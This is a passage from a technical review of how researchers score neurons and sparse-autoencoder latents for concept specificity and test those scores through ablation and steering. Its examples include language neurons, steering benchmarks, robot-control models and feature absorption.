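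None of this shows that the neurons carry chemistry as a subject, because Chen and colleagues found neurons for each question and then measured the related effect on the same question. In one small test on new questions, they pooled the neurons for a subject and picked the option whose probability had the largest total gradient with respect to those neurons. This was right 67 per cent of the time in chemistry, compared with 71 per cent for the model and 25 per cent for guessing. The test had only about 20 questions per subject. They also did not try it with another subject's neurons, so the pooled neurons may be useful for choosing answers in general.

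Subtraction is another way to bring in a contrast. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) looked for neurons in GPT-2 large that contribute to gender stereotypes. They switched off each neuron, measured the absolute change in the log-probabilities of words like "he" and "king", and subtracted the absolute change for words like "she" and "queen". A neuron that affects all gendered words equally scores zero, however strong it is. But a neuron with effects of 1.0 and 0.9 gets the same score as one with effects of 0.1 and 0, although only the second is specific. To save time, they also sent each edited layer's output straight to the final prediction step, so their scores miss any effect the neuron has through the layers in between.

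### Weighting the words of the answer

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, but when a model's output is a whole sentence, a researcher has to decide which words count. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) uses IDF to decide. It studies two models that take images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on four tasks: answering questions about a picture, reading text in it, describing it and matching it with a caption.

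Their method needs no gradients. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to the model's running list of numbers. The method measures how far this pattern points towards the tokens of the right answer. It then disrupts the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that matter most for the task, and scores each neuron by how much its contribution falls.

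For descriptions of pictures, "a" and "on" would count as much as "cat" and "shoe" if all tokens had equal weight. Wang and colleagues therefore weight each token by

log((N + 1) / (descriptions containing the token + 1)) + 1

where N is the number of pictures, here 7,000. A token that occurs in the descriptions of every picture gets a weight of 1, and one that occurs for only 20 pictures gets 6.8. This is IDF in its original role of weighting words, and it says nothing about how common a neuron is. It changes which output the researcher asks about, so that a neuron gets more credit for promoting "shoe" than for promoting "a". The control experiments vary the choice of heads and neurons but not these weights, so they don't show how much IDF contributes.

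Wang and colleagues also tested QRNCA on questions about pictures and compared it with their own method, which doesn't use IDF there. They switched off the top 1 per cent of neurons ranked by each method. Accuracy fell by 20.8 per cent in LLaVA and 24.5 per cent in Qwen with QRNCA's neurons, and by 27.3 and 36.5 per cent with those from their own method. Switching off neurons chosen by the entropy of their firing lowered accuracy by only 3.2 per cent in LLaVA and raised it by 2.4 per cent in Qwen. This result isn't evidence against LAPE, because the version they tested gives the highest rank to neurons that fire on about half of the inputs, whichever inputs those are.

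Their results also show what inverse frequency would cost if a researcher applied it across tasks. Wang and colleagues grouped the top neurons by the tasks that shared them and switched off one group at a time:

| Neurons important for | Fall in question accuracy: LLaVA | Fall in question accuracy: Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| questions only | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| questions and caption matching | 10.7% | 26.0% |
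| all four tasks | 1.4% | 4.1% |

The groups differ in size, so the figures don't give the effect per neuron. Still, removing the neurons that all four tasks share would lose little here, whereas a weight that favours neurons with a single task would demote the group the questions depend on most. That group isn't specific to questions, though, since switching it off also made caption matching worse, by 6.3 per cent in LLaVA and 3.4 per cent in Qwen.

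## Testing the score by ablation and steering

Ablation and steering change a component and let the rest of the network run, so they measure the effects that gradients only predict. The result can depend heavily on what the researcher replaces the component with and where they look for side effects.

### Setting up the test

The simplest ablation sets an activation to zero. This suits latents, because an SAE already sets most of them to zero at any given token, but it can be a poor choice for neurons. Suppose a neuron averages 5.0 on ordinary texts and 5.2 on chemistry texts. Later layers may depend on a value near 5, so setting the neuron to zero could spoil every answer, although only 0.2 of its activation relates to chemistry. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over the contrast set, here the ordinary texts, which removes only the 0.2 on average. Resampled ablation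 replaces it with the neuron's activation on a randomly chosen contrast text. This also preserves the neuron's usual variation, but the result depends on which text is chosen, so the researcher has to repeat the ablation and average the results.

A latent isn't part of the model, so ablating one means encoding the activations with the SAE, changing the latent and writing the rebuilt activations back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also add back whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Without this step, the edit removes that part too, which can severely reduce performance. Grant and colleagues passed the activations of one robot-control model through an SAE that worked on averages over 50 action tokens. The SAE captured more than 95 per cent of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent with no latent ablated. The right baseline is therefore a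 run with the SAE in place and every latent unchanged.

Almost any edit does some damage, so the researcher also needs to ablate random components for comparison. Matching them for overall firing rate is not enough. Component A fires on 200 of the 10,000 texts, 160 of them about chemistry. A random component that fires on 200 texts will fire on about four chemistry texts, and setting it to zero can't affect the other 196 chemistry texts. Ablating A could therefore do more damage on chemistry texts just because A fires on more of them. A stricter control comes from the same layer, fires about as often as A on chemistry texts and has activations of similar size there, but also fires on many other texts, as B does.

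Side effects can only appear on texts where the edit changes something. Suppose that ablating a component lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 1 wherever the component fires, whatever the topic:

| Component | Average loss on chemistry texts | Average loss on other texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.004 | 196 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.194 | 4.9 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.046 | 19.6 |

Ablating E harms tennis texts as much as chemistry texts, but tennis makes up only 5 per cent of the other texts, so the average obscures most of the harm. Reporting the worst-affected topic alongside the average would show it. The ratios in the table also equal p/q, the ratio of firing rates already used in the specificity score, so a high ratio can repeat the score instead of testing it. The loss per firing adds new information because it shows whether later layers use the component.

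As with probes, the final measurement needs fresh texts. For ablation and steering, these texts must also not have been used to choose the replacement value or the steering strength.

### An early answer from image networks

Before language models, researchers ran this test on image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) scored units by class selectivity. This score compares a unit's average activation for its favourite class with its average for all others. When they ablated units, selectivity poorly predicted how much the network's accuracy fell. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead changed selectivity during training. Penalising it raised one network's accuracy by over 2 per cent, while rewarding it lowered accuracy in all the networks they tried.

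Selective units are thus not especially important to a network as a whole, but overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance to a single class. If a network sorts images into 100 equally common classes, removing a unit that only one class depends on can lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### Language neurons

Researchers have tested language neurons more often. Tang and colleagues used an entropy score (LAPE) to assign neurons to languages. When they set the neurons for one language to zero, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, with less harm to most others. They could also influence which language the model wrote in by setting neurons to their average values.

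If these neurons carry a language, strengthening them might help a model in languages it handles poorly. Mondal and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral Nemo (12B). They trained each model on a task in English, then tested it in another language while setting that language's neurons to their mean or 90th percentile. The largest gain was 0.6 percentage points at judging whether one sentence follows from another and 3.2 points at answering questions about a passage, where some losses exceeded 20 points. Fine-tuning the language neurons didn't help either, and fine-tuning random neurons worked about as well. In both cases they also trained the attention layers, which may account for most of the effect of fine-tuning.

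Mondal and colleagues also set the neurons to zero, and concluded that this did little harm to performance on the tasks. That is true of the sentence task, where zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered performance by at most 1.5 points, but their results for question answering look different. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give credit for partly correct answers. The percentile method considers one language at a time, so it has no contrast set.

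| Model and language | Unchanged | LAPE neurons at zero | Percentile neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 73.5 | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 64.1 | 49.9 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 77.5 | 63.2 | 78.5 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 74.6 | 45.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 66.9 | 51.7 | 63.8 |
| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 74.9 | 53.3 | 76.2 |

Zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered the scores by 4 to 30 points, while zeroing the percentile neurons lowered them by at most 3. So LAPE, which compares languages, found neurons with larger effects, unless the two sets differed greatly in size. The neurons also seem to matter more when the model writes an answer than when it only chooses a label.

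Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, studied strengthening in more detail, across 18 languages and six models. They set LAPE's neurons to the highest average activation over a sentence recorded for the target language. In more than 90 per cent of cases on average, this made the answer in the target language more likely relative to the same answer in the original language. The measure counts a shift of any size, so the model may still have preferred the original language in many of these cases. Neurons from a looser method, which accepts any neuron that is active on every sentence of a language, steered less well.

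Strengthening the French neurons in SeaLLMs3-7B could make the model use French, but it didn't make it a better translator. Rahmanisa and colleagues had the model translate English sentences and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. When the prompt didn't name the target language, strengthening these neurons raised the score for French from 0.3 to 25.0. When the prompt asked for French, the same edit lowered the score from 30.5 to 29.1.

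On tests of knowledge and reasoning, strengthening a language's own neurons changed the average accuracy in that language by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and test. Strengthening other languages' neurons usually lowered accuracy, by an average of 3.4 to 7.2 points on one reasoning test.

*Language Arithmetics* disputes the negative findings of Mondal and colleagues. Its method adds the target language's average activation to each neuron instead of overwriting it, which preserves information about the current text. The researchers tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in each of 21 languages and trying to force an answer in another language. They set the neurons of the question's language to zero and strengthened those of the target language. Adding worked in 55.4 per cent of cases and overwriting in 42.8 per cent. Adding without zeroing worked in 43.3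 per cent.

The study also reports gains of up to 10 to 20 per cent on translation, question answering and other tasks. Unlike Mondal and colleagues, the researchers did not first train the models on the tasks, which probably left more room to improve. Some of the gains don't look specific to a language. Performance in Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers strengthened the neurons of almost any language, and performance in some Romance and Germanic languages improved when they strengthened Chinese or Tibetan neurons.

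The best-controlled comparison is from September 2026. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tests LAPE, the revised score from Zhang and colleagues, and its own score, which measures how much a neuron's activations overlap between languages. The researchers replaced the activations of each language's neurons with their average over the other languages. These are the resulting falls in accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

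| Neurons chosen by | Reading: same language | Reading: other languages | Maths: same language | Maths: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 2.75 | 0.07 | 6.96 | 0.88 |
| revised score | 1.22 | −0.02 | 4.40 | 0.30 |
| overlap | 4.94 | −0.02 | 9.44 | 0.18 |

All three sets have specific effects, although the effects on reading are modest. The unedited model got 47 per cent right on a test where guessing gives 25 per cent. Even ablating the overlap method's neurons removed less than a quarter of that 22-point margin, so most of the model's reading ability in a language doesn't depend on them.

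Mean ablation shifts a neuron most when its activations differ most between languages, and the overlap method selects neurons for this difference. The damage could therefore come from the size of the edit. To check, the researchers took random neurons from the same layers and shifted them by the same number of standard deviations. Shifting the random neurons raised the model's average prediction error per token by 0.013 in both the target language and the others. Ablating the selected neurons raised it by 1.198 in the target language and 0.006 in the others.

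A further experiment split the neurons according to which method had chosen them:

| Chosen by | Neurons | Rise in error: same language | Rise in error: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| overlap only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |

The neurons that only LAPE selected were the largest group and made up nearly four fifths of its list. Ablating them damaged their own language less, and other languages more, than ablating any other group. Low entropy of firing rates is therefore evidence that the list as a whole has a language-specific effect, but only weak evidence that any one neuron on it does.

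Some of the neurons that LAPE misses have negative activations in their own language. To test their effect for English, the researchers gave the model text in one language and edited neurons to make it continue in another. Editing LAPE's 61 English neurons switched the output into English 97 per cent of the time, but out of English only 1 per cent of the time. Editing an equally small set of neurons with negative activations switched it out of English 76 per cent of the time and into English 43 per cent of the time. If the researchers had tested only switches out of English, LAPE's neurons would have looked useless.

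Chinese does not fit the pattern of one set of neurons per language. Ablating the neurons that the overlap method assigned only to Chinese raised the error by 0.01. Ablating the 232 neurons it assigned to both Chinese and Japanese raised the error by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese.

The evidence still supports the claims that these neurons affect language and that the effect is largely specific to one language or a few related ones. It is strongest for their influence on predicting text and choosing the output language. Strengthening them has mostly failed to carry skills from one language to another, and the remaining gains are small or inconsistent.

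### Input scores and output scores

The same question applies to SAE latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each latent one score for what activates it and another for what it does. To compute either score, they first multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token predictions. They then list the 20 tokens the latent would promote most if it acted directly on the output.

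For the input score, they take sentences that strongly activate the latent and note the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are also on the list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the highest activation of any latent. They then take the token from the list that the model now ranks highest and compute

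(1 − rank / size of the vocabulary) × probability

The output score is this value minus the same value without the edit.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Moderate steering with it never made the model produce the word, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

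Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were often high and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. The few latents that scored high on both tended to promote words that accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a latent whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

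Specific latents may still affect the output often, because the input score measures whether a latent fires on the same tokens that it promotes, not whether it fires on one concept and little else. A latent that fires on the names of acids and promotes "reacts" would have an input score of zero, however specific it was to chemistry.

Filtering by output score improved steering. Without a filter, the steered texts contained 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list on average. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, but keeping random sets of the same size made no difference. The test is somewhat circular, though, because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list.

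AxBench is a more independent test. It asks a model to follow an instruction while working in a given concept, and a second model rates the concept, the fluency and how well the text follows the instruction. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. For Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, AxBench's original run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
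| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| putting the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to AxBench's original run. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter raised scores by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filter also drops concepts whose latents fail it, so the filtered average presumably covers an easier set of concepts than the averages for LoRA and prompting.

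### Choosing latents with labelled texts

Jørgensen and Hansen reply to AxBench's conclusion that even simple baselines beat SAEs. AxBench relied on descriptions of latents that a language model wrote from a few activating texts. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including one on chemistry, labelled with the tags users had given them.

A latent counts as firing on a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the tokens. They choose the share that works best for each pair of latent and tag, from 5 to 95 per cent. They then score the pair with a version of F1 that treats every tag as if it applied to one post in a thousand. In terms of the firing rates p and q, it is

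2p / (1 + p + 999q)

This score heavily penalizes firing on the wrong texts. Component A scores 0.27, E 0.04, C 0.03, B 0.01 and D 0, so the score ranks the five components in much the same order as the offer weight does. The researchers discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best pairs in each forum.

On AxBench's scale, the chosen latents of Gemma-2-9B steered about as well as LoRA for several forums, but prompting did better. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which is the more important result for specificity scores. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their latents with random ones, using the old machine-written descriptions for both, and the chosen latents still steered better. They call it surprising that a score computed only from activations and labels picked out latents with stronger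 effects, because a correlation doesn't guarantee an effect.

Other parts of the method also favoured the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each latent, while AxBench used one strength for all. The tags are simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept the pairs that matched best, but someone who needs a latent for chemistry can't switch to an easier tag. AxBench's ratings would reveal garbled text, but not whether steering with a chemistry latent had also changed the model's answers about tennis.

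### Robots and personality traits

Grant and colleagues used effect size and frequency to choose latents for concepts such as objects and motions in five models that control robots, then ablated single latents. In 28 to 92 per cent of concept-task pairs, depending on the model, removing one latent did not affect the robot's success. They think the models spread each concept over several latents.

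In a larger intervention, the researchers recorded a model's activations during one task and copied those from two layers into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the path of the recorded task 99.6 per cent of the time, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. So these layers carry the movement, even where removing a single latent makes no difference. Redundancy among the latents could explain this, but some of the chosen latents may be irrelevant. Ablating them in groups would help to distinguish these explanations.

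Two of the models were much more fragile. In most of their layers, at least 40 per cent of the single-latent ablations lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. This doesn't show that those latents carry their assigned concepts, because an ablation that stops the robot from moving its arm would also make it fail every task.

The choice of tasks can also hide an effect. A probe identified the type of instruction the models had received with over 99 per cent accuracy. When only one task made sense in the scene, one model succeeded 96 per cent of the time without an instruction and 100 per cent with the right one. When the scene allowed several tasks, its success rate fell from 98 to 12 per cent without an instruction. Someone who ablated the components for instructions and tested only the first kind of scene might conclude that the model never used them.

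Harada and Hamada found that changing neurons' values shifted a probe's output much more often than it shifted the model's answer. Their models read a statement from a personality questionnaire and named one of five traits. For each trait, they selected the 30 per cent of neurons with the highest average precision. To switch from one trait to another, they set the new trait's neurons to their 99th percentile and the old trait's neurons to their 1st percentile. For some traits, a probe then detected the new trait in more than 80 per cent of cases. The model named the new trait in at most about 50 per cent of cases, and often switched to Extraversion instead.

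The edits that changed the model's answers covered the whole network. Edits to layer 16 alone, where the probe was tested, almost never made the model name the new trait. Such edits easily influence a probe because the edited neurons add directly to the activations it reads. Later layers may use other information, or other components may counteract the edit, as Harada and Hamada suggest. The same 60 statements were used to choose and test the neurons, so even the modest effects on the answers may be smaller with new statements.

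### Backups and unnatural activations

If ablating a component has no effect, the network may still use it, because a duplicate like A's copy may supply the signal. Other parts of the network can also change their output to compensate. When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers of a language model in *The Hydra Effect*, another layer changed its output and made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

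Something similar happens with neurons for whole languages. *Language Arithmetics* reports that when the English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were switched off, the model answered a few English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. When the French neurons were switched off as well, the answers shifted mainly to Russian. Some answers stayed in English in both cases.

Ablating components together can reveal backups. If removing A lowers the log-probability by 0.02, removing its copy lowers it by 0.02, and removing both lowers it by 1.0, then each component compensates when the other is removed. This test is practical for a short list of high-scoring components, but even 20 components have 190 pairs and over a million subsets. A researcher can also hold later components at their original activations while ablating A, which prevents them from compensating. This measures A's effect without compensation,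 which may be larger than its effect when later components can respond.

A stronger edit can overcome backups, but it also makes false effects more likely. Farrell and colleagues looked for latents they could edit to suppress a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Setting the latents to zero was ineffective, so they had to use negative values. An SAE never gives a latent a negative activation, so no ordinary text would put the model in this state. Editing many latents at once removed more knowledge, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method that doesn't use an SAE.

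An edit can set each neuron to an ordinary value and still produce a combination that rarely occurs. Mondal and colleagues set the percentile neurons in Mistral Nemo to their 10th percentile, a value that each neuron regularly passes. Question-answering scores fell from 67–75 to 7–17, although setting the same neurons to zero had barely changed the scores. On ordinary text, hundreds of neurons would hardly ever all be at their 10th percentile at every token, so the drop is weak evidence about what they normally do.

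Removing a whole layer raises the same problem. In one of the robot models that Grant and colleagues tested, setting any one of the 24 layers to zero reduced the success rate to zero on every group of tasks. An experimenter who tried only one layer could easily have concluded that it carried whatever concept they were looking for.

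## Finding out why a score misfires on shared and polysemantic components

A researcher can count firings correctly, apply the right formula and still choose a component that has little to do with chemistry. They can usually narrow down the cause by checking which texts the component fires on and which chemistry texts it misses.

### A second concept that the contrast set leaves out

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an example of an image-classifier neuron that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Someone looking for a lipstick neuron would probably compare pictures of lipstick with pictures of faces, other cosmetics and household objects. Without wild boars in the comparison, the neuron would look perfectly specific to lipstick.

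Component E has the same problem with chemistry and tennis. Leaving the 500 tennis texts out of the contrast set reduces the total to 9,500 inputs and raises E's RSJ weight from 5.21 to

log(180.5 × 9,300.5 / (0.5 × 20.5)) = 12.0

Almost all of the increase comes from the drop in wrong firings from 450 to zero. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval around the new weight, 9.2 to 14.8, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it allows for chance within the sampled topics but not for topics missing from the sample.

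In the relevance theory, q is the firing rate on all non-relevant documents. A search engine has the whole collection in its index, but a contrast set is only a sample of everything that isn't chemistry. Random sampling will catch a common topic like tennis, but a sample needs about 3,000 texts to have a 95 per cent chance of including a topic that makes up one text in a thousand.

If a component's weight drops sharply when a new topic joins the contrast set, it may well be polysemantic. It is often quicker to check by running the component over a large body of unlabelled text and reading what it fires on. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model describes a neuron's strongest inputs, and the method splits the description into separate conditions and groups them by meaning. The paper reports about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two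 and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. But if E fired harder on tennis than on chemistry, its strongest inputs might all be about tennis, so it is safer to draw examples from the whole range of activations.

An odd mixture of inputs can also be a single pattern that people have no word for. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, go further and treat whatever activates a neuron as a concept, so whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on human vocabulary. The distinction makes no practical difference to someone who wants to change only chemistry answers, because ablating E could still affect answers about tennis.

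### Concepts at different activation strengths

E may still be useful if it responds to its two concepts at different strengths. Suppose it fires weakly on 150 chemistry texts and 60 tennis texts, and strongly on 30 chemistry texts and 390 tennis texts. Then 71 per cent of its weak firings are on chemistry, but only 7 per cent of its strong ones. BM25 counts stronger firing as better evidence of chemistry, so it would give the tennis texts more weight. Giving each level its own RSJ weight corrects this, with 7.03 for weak firings and 3.57 for strong ones.

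*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that many real neurons behave somewhat like this. Here a "neuron" is one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next, mostly in the second-to-last layer. For each concept, a neuron's activations roughly follow a bell curve, and the curves for different concepts often have different centres. Haider and colleagues define a concept's range as the neuron's average activation for that concept, plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. To remove the concept, they set a neuron to zero only when its activation falls within that range.

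The table compares this with setting the same neurons to zero on every input. The numbers are falls in classification accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Target concept: always zero | Target concept: zero in range | Other concepts: always zero | Other concepts: zero in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
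| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Restricting the edit to a range reduces the harm to other concepts and barely weakens the effect on the target. It also does less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with ranges and to about 12 without them.

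The remaining harm in Llama is severe, and the edits cover 30 per cent of the layer's neurons. Haider and colleagues chose these neurons for their high average activation on the target concept, without a contrast set, so the selection probably includes many that are always active. The ranges also overlap more than the idea suggests. In Llama, they overlapped by more than three quarters in 42 per cent of the comparisons between two emotions, and by less than a quarter in only 4 per cent. Wide ranges increase the overlap. If two concepts have equally wide bell curves with centres two standard deviations apart, the range for one contains 69 per cent of the other's activations.

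Switching off SAE latents only within the concept's range also reduces the damage to the model. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off chosen latents on every input raised perplexity by 9.5 with a smaller SAE and 6.2 with a larger one. Limiting this to the concept's range cut the increases to 1.0 and 0.3, but accuracy on other concepts still fell by 14 and 10 points.

Another remedy is to require several components to fire together. If A and E fire independently within each set of texts, both fire on about 144 chemistry texts and only two others. This lowers recall, since either one alone finds at least 160 chemistry texts. It also has a geometric limit, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove for SAEs in which whether a latent fires doesn't depend on the other latents' activations. Any group of latents that fires together on two points also fires together on every point between them. If some tennis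 texts lie between chemistry texts in activation space, no such group can fire together on all the chemistry texts without also firing on those tennis texts.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, need no contrast set because they split a neuron's weights instead of its activations. They search for directions close to the neuron's weights that strongly favour a few vocabulary tokens, hiding each direction's tokens before searching for the next. To check a direction, they have a language model write texts that match its description, then test whether these activate the neuron more than neutral texts do. Between 46 and 71 per cent of directions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 34 to 49 per cent for the better of two SAE-based methods. The directions are useful candidates for the contrast set, although a meaning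 that no small group of tokens expresses would be hard to find this way.

### Components that every task needs

Later layers use a shared component for several topics, so adding topics to the contrast set may not help. Component B fires on 95 per cent of chemistry texts and 19 per cent of the others. It might respond to numbers with units, which matter in chemistry but also in recipes and physics. That makes B unsuitable for changing only chemistry answers, but it is still worth keeping when the aim is to learn what the model needs to answer chemistry questions, even though it has the lowest IDF of the five components.

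A component that fires on 95 per cent of each set has an RSJ weight of about −0.05 and an IDF of 0.05. Both values are right as measures of evidence, because the component's firing is almost no evidence of the topic. Dropping a word that occurs in nearly every document hardly changes a search engine's ranking, but removing this component could change the network's output substantially, because later layers may depend on it.

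Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found neurons that almost everything a model does seems to depend on. They counted each row or column of a model's weight matrices as a neuron, including those in the attention layers. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, code and a multilingual task, and kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four. Then they set more and more of the top neurons to zero until the model broke down, and called the resulting set keystone neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has only 90 of them, or 0.0072 per cent of its neurons.

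| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual tasks | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| keystone neurons at zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| as many random neurons at zero | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |

The set was chosen on the condition that it caused the breakdown, so the controls are more informative. Neither much larger random sets nor neurons with unusually large weights reproduced it. Replacing the keystone neurons' activations with their averages also reduced every score to zero, so later layers need the activations' changing values, not just a constant. The choice of prompts mattered little, since the sets for this model overlapped by 97 per cent when Ji and colleagues repeated the search with different prompts of the same four kinds.

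A score of zero on a multiple-choice test is worse than guessing, which suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers. The score doesn't show what the neurons contribute to any one subject. Ji and colleagues did not compute specificity scores, but neurons that are highly active on every kind of prompt should rank near the bottom of any list based on IDF or entropy.

A shared component can still be a good place to make a specific change. When Ji and colleagues trained only the keystone neurons of the same model on mathematics, the model's score on a set of competition problems rose from 49.6 to 51.2 per cent, while its general knowledge score fell from 70.9 to 69.8. Training all the weights on the same data lowered the mathematics score to 31.4 and the general knowledge score to 62.5. Ablation would not have revealed this difference, because it would have shown only that the keystone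 neurons matter for everything.

Damage to unrelated answers is the clearest sign that a high-scoring component is shared. Chen and colleagues improved specificity by removing neurons that mattered for many questions. But the model also uses some of those neurons for chemistry, so the remaining components may not be enough to produce a chemistry answer.

### One concept spread over several latents

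An SAE can also lack a single latent for a concept because of feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each new latent is easy to understand, but none covers punctuation as a whole.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a less obvious problem in *A is for Absorption*. They studied latents for the first letters of words, which anyone can label exactly. One latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B fires fairly reliably on words that start with S (F1 of 0.81). But it does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead.

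The "short" latent carries some of the "starts with S" information that the main latent would otherwise carry. Its direction points only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main latent's does, but its activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so the two contribute similar amounts. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on whether the model could name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

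Absorption happens because SAE training rewards using few latents at once. An SAE could represent "short" with two latents, one for the word and one for its first letter. But if the direction of the "short" latent includes the first letter, the SAE can reconstruct the activations just as well with that latent alone. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a small simulation by letting one concept occur only when another did. When all the concepts occurred independently, each got its own clean latent.

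Both problems change the counts. Suppose that a single chemistry latent would fire on 180 chemistry texts and 20 others, and compare what happens if it splits in half or loses the texts on acids to a separate latent:

| Latent | Chemistry texts | Other texts | RSJ weight | Offer weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one latent for chemistry | 180 | 20 | 8.34 | 7.49 |
| each half after splitting | 90 | 10 | 6.64 | 2.98 |
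| general latent after absorption | 120 | 18 | 6.67 | 3.99 |
| acid latent after absorption | 60 | 2 | 7.43 | 2.23 |

After absorption, the RSJ weight ranks the narrow acid latent above the general one. The offer weight keeps them in the right order, but both scores are much lower than the intact latent's, so a researcher might conclude that the network has no good chemistry component.

Absorption also breaks the independence assumption in an unusual direction, because the latents fire together too rarely. If the general and acid latents were independent within the chemistry texts, they would fire together on 36 of them, but they never do. Duplicate components instead fire together too often, which leads to double counting.

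The missed texts are the best clue. A noisy latent will miss chemistry texts of all kinds, but after absorption the missed texts share a narrow subject. To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues add latents to a probe one at a time and look for a jump in F1 of more than 0.03. To detect absorption, they find words that all the main latents miss but a probe on the model's own activations classifies correctly. They then ablate other latents on those words, and count a word as absorbed if one latent has a clearly larger effect than the rest and points partly in the probe's direction.

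This test probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores cases where several latents take over together. It also doesn't work past layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has copied the first letter to a later token. Much of the evidence comes from spelling, though *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the measurement to families of related concepts.

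Once the related latents are known, counting a text as a hit when any of them fires restores the original counts of 180 and 20. With dozens of narrow latents, though, their stray firings also produce more false hits. A researcher can also change the SAE. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more in wider and sparser ones. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced absorption by disrupting patterns of word co-occurrence in the training text.

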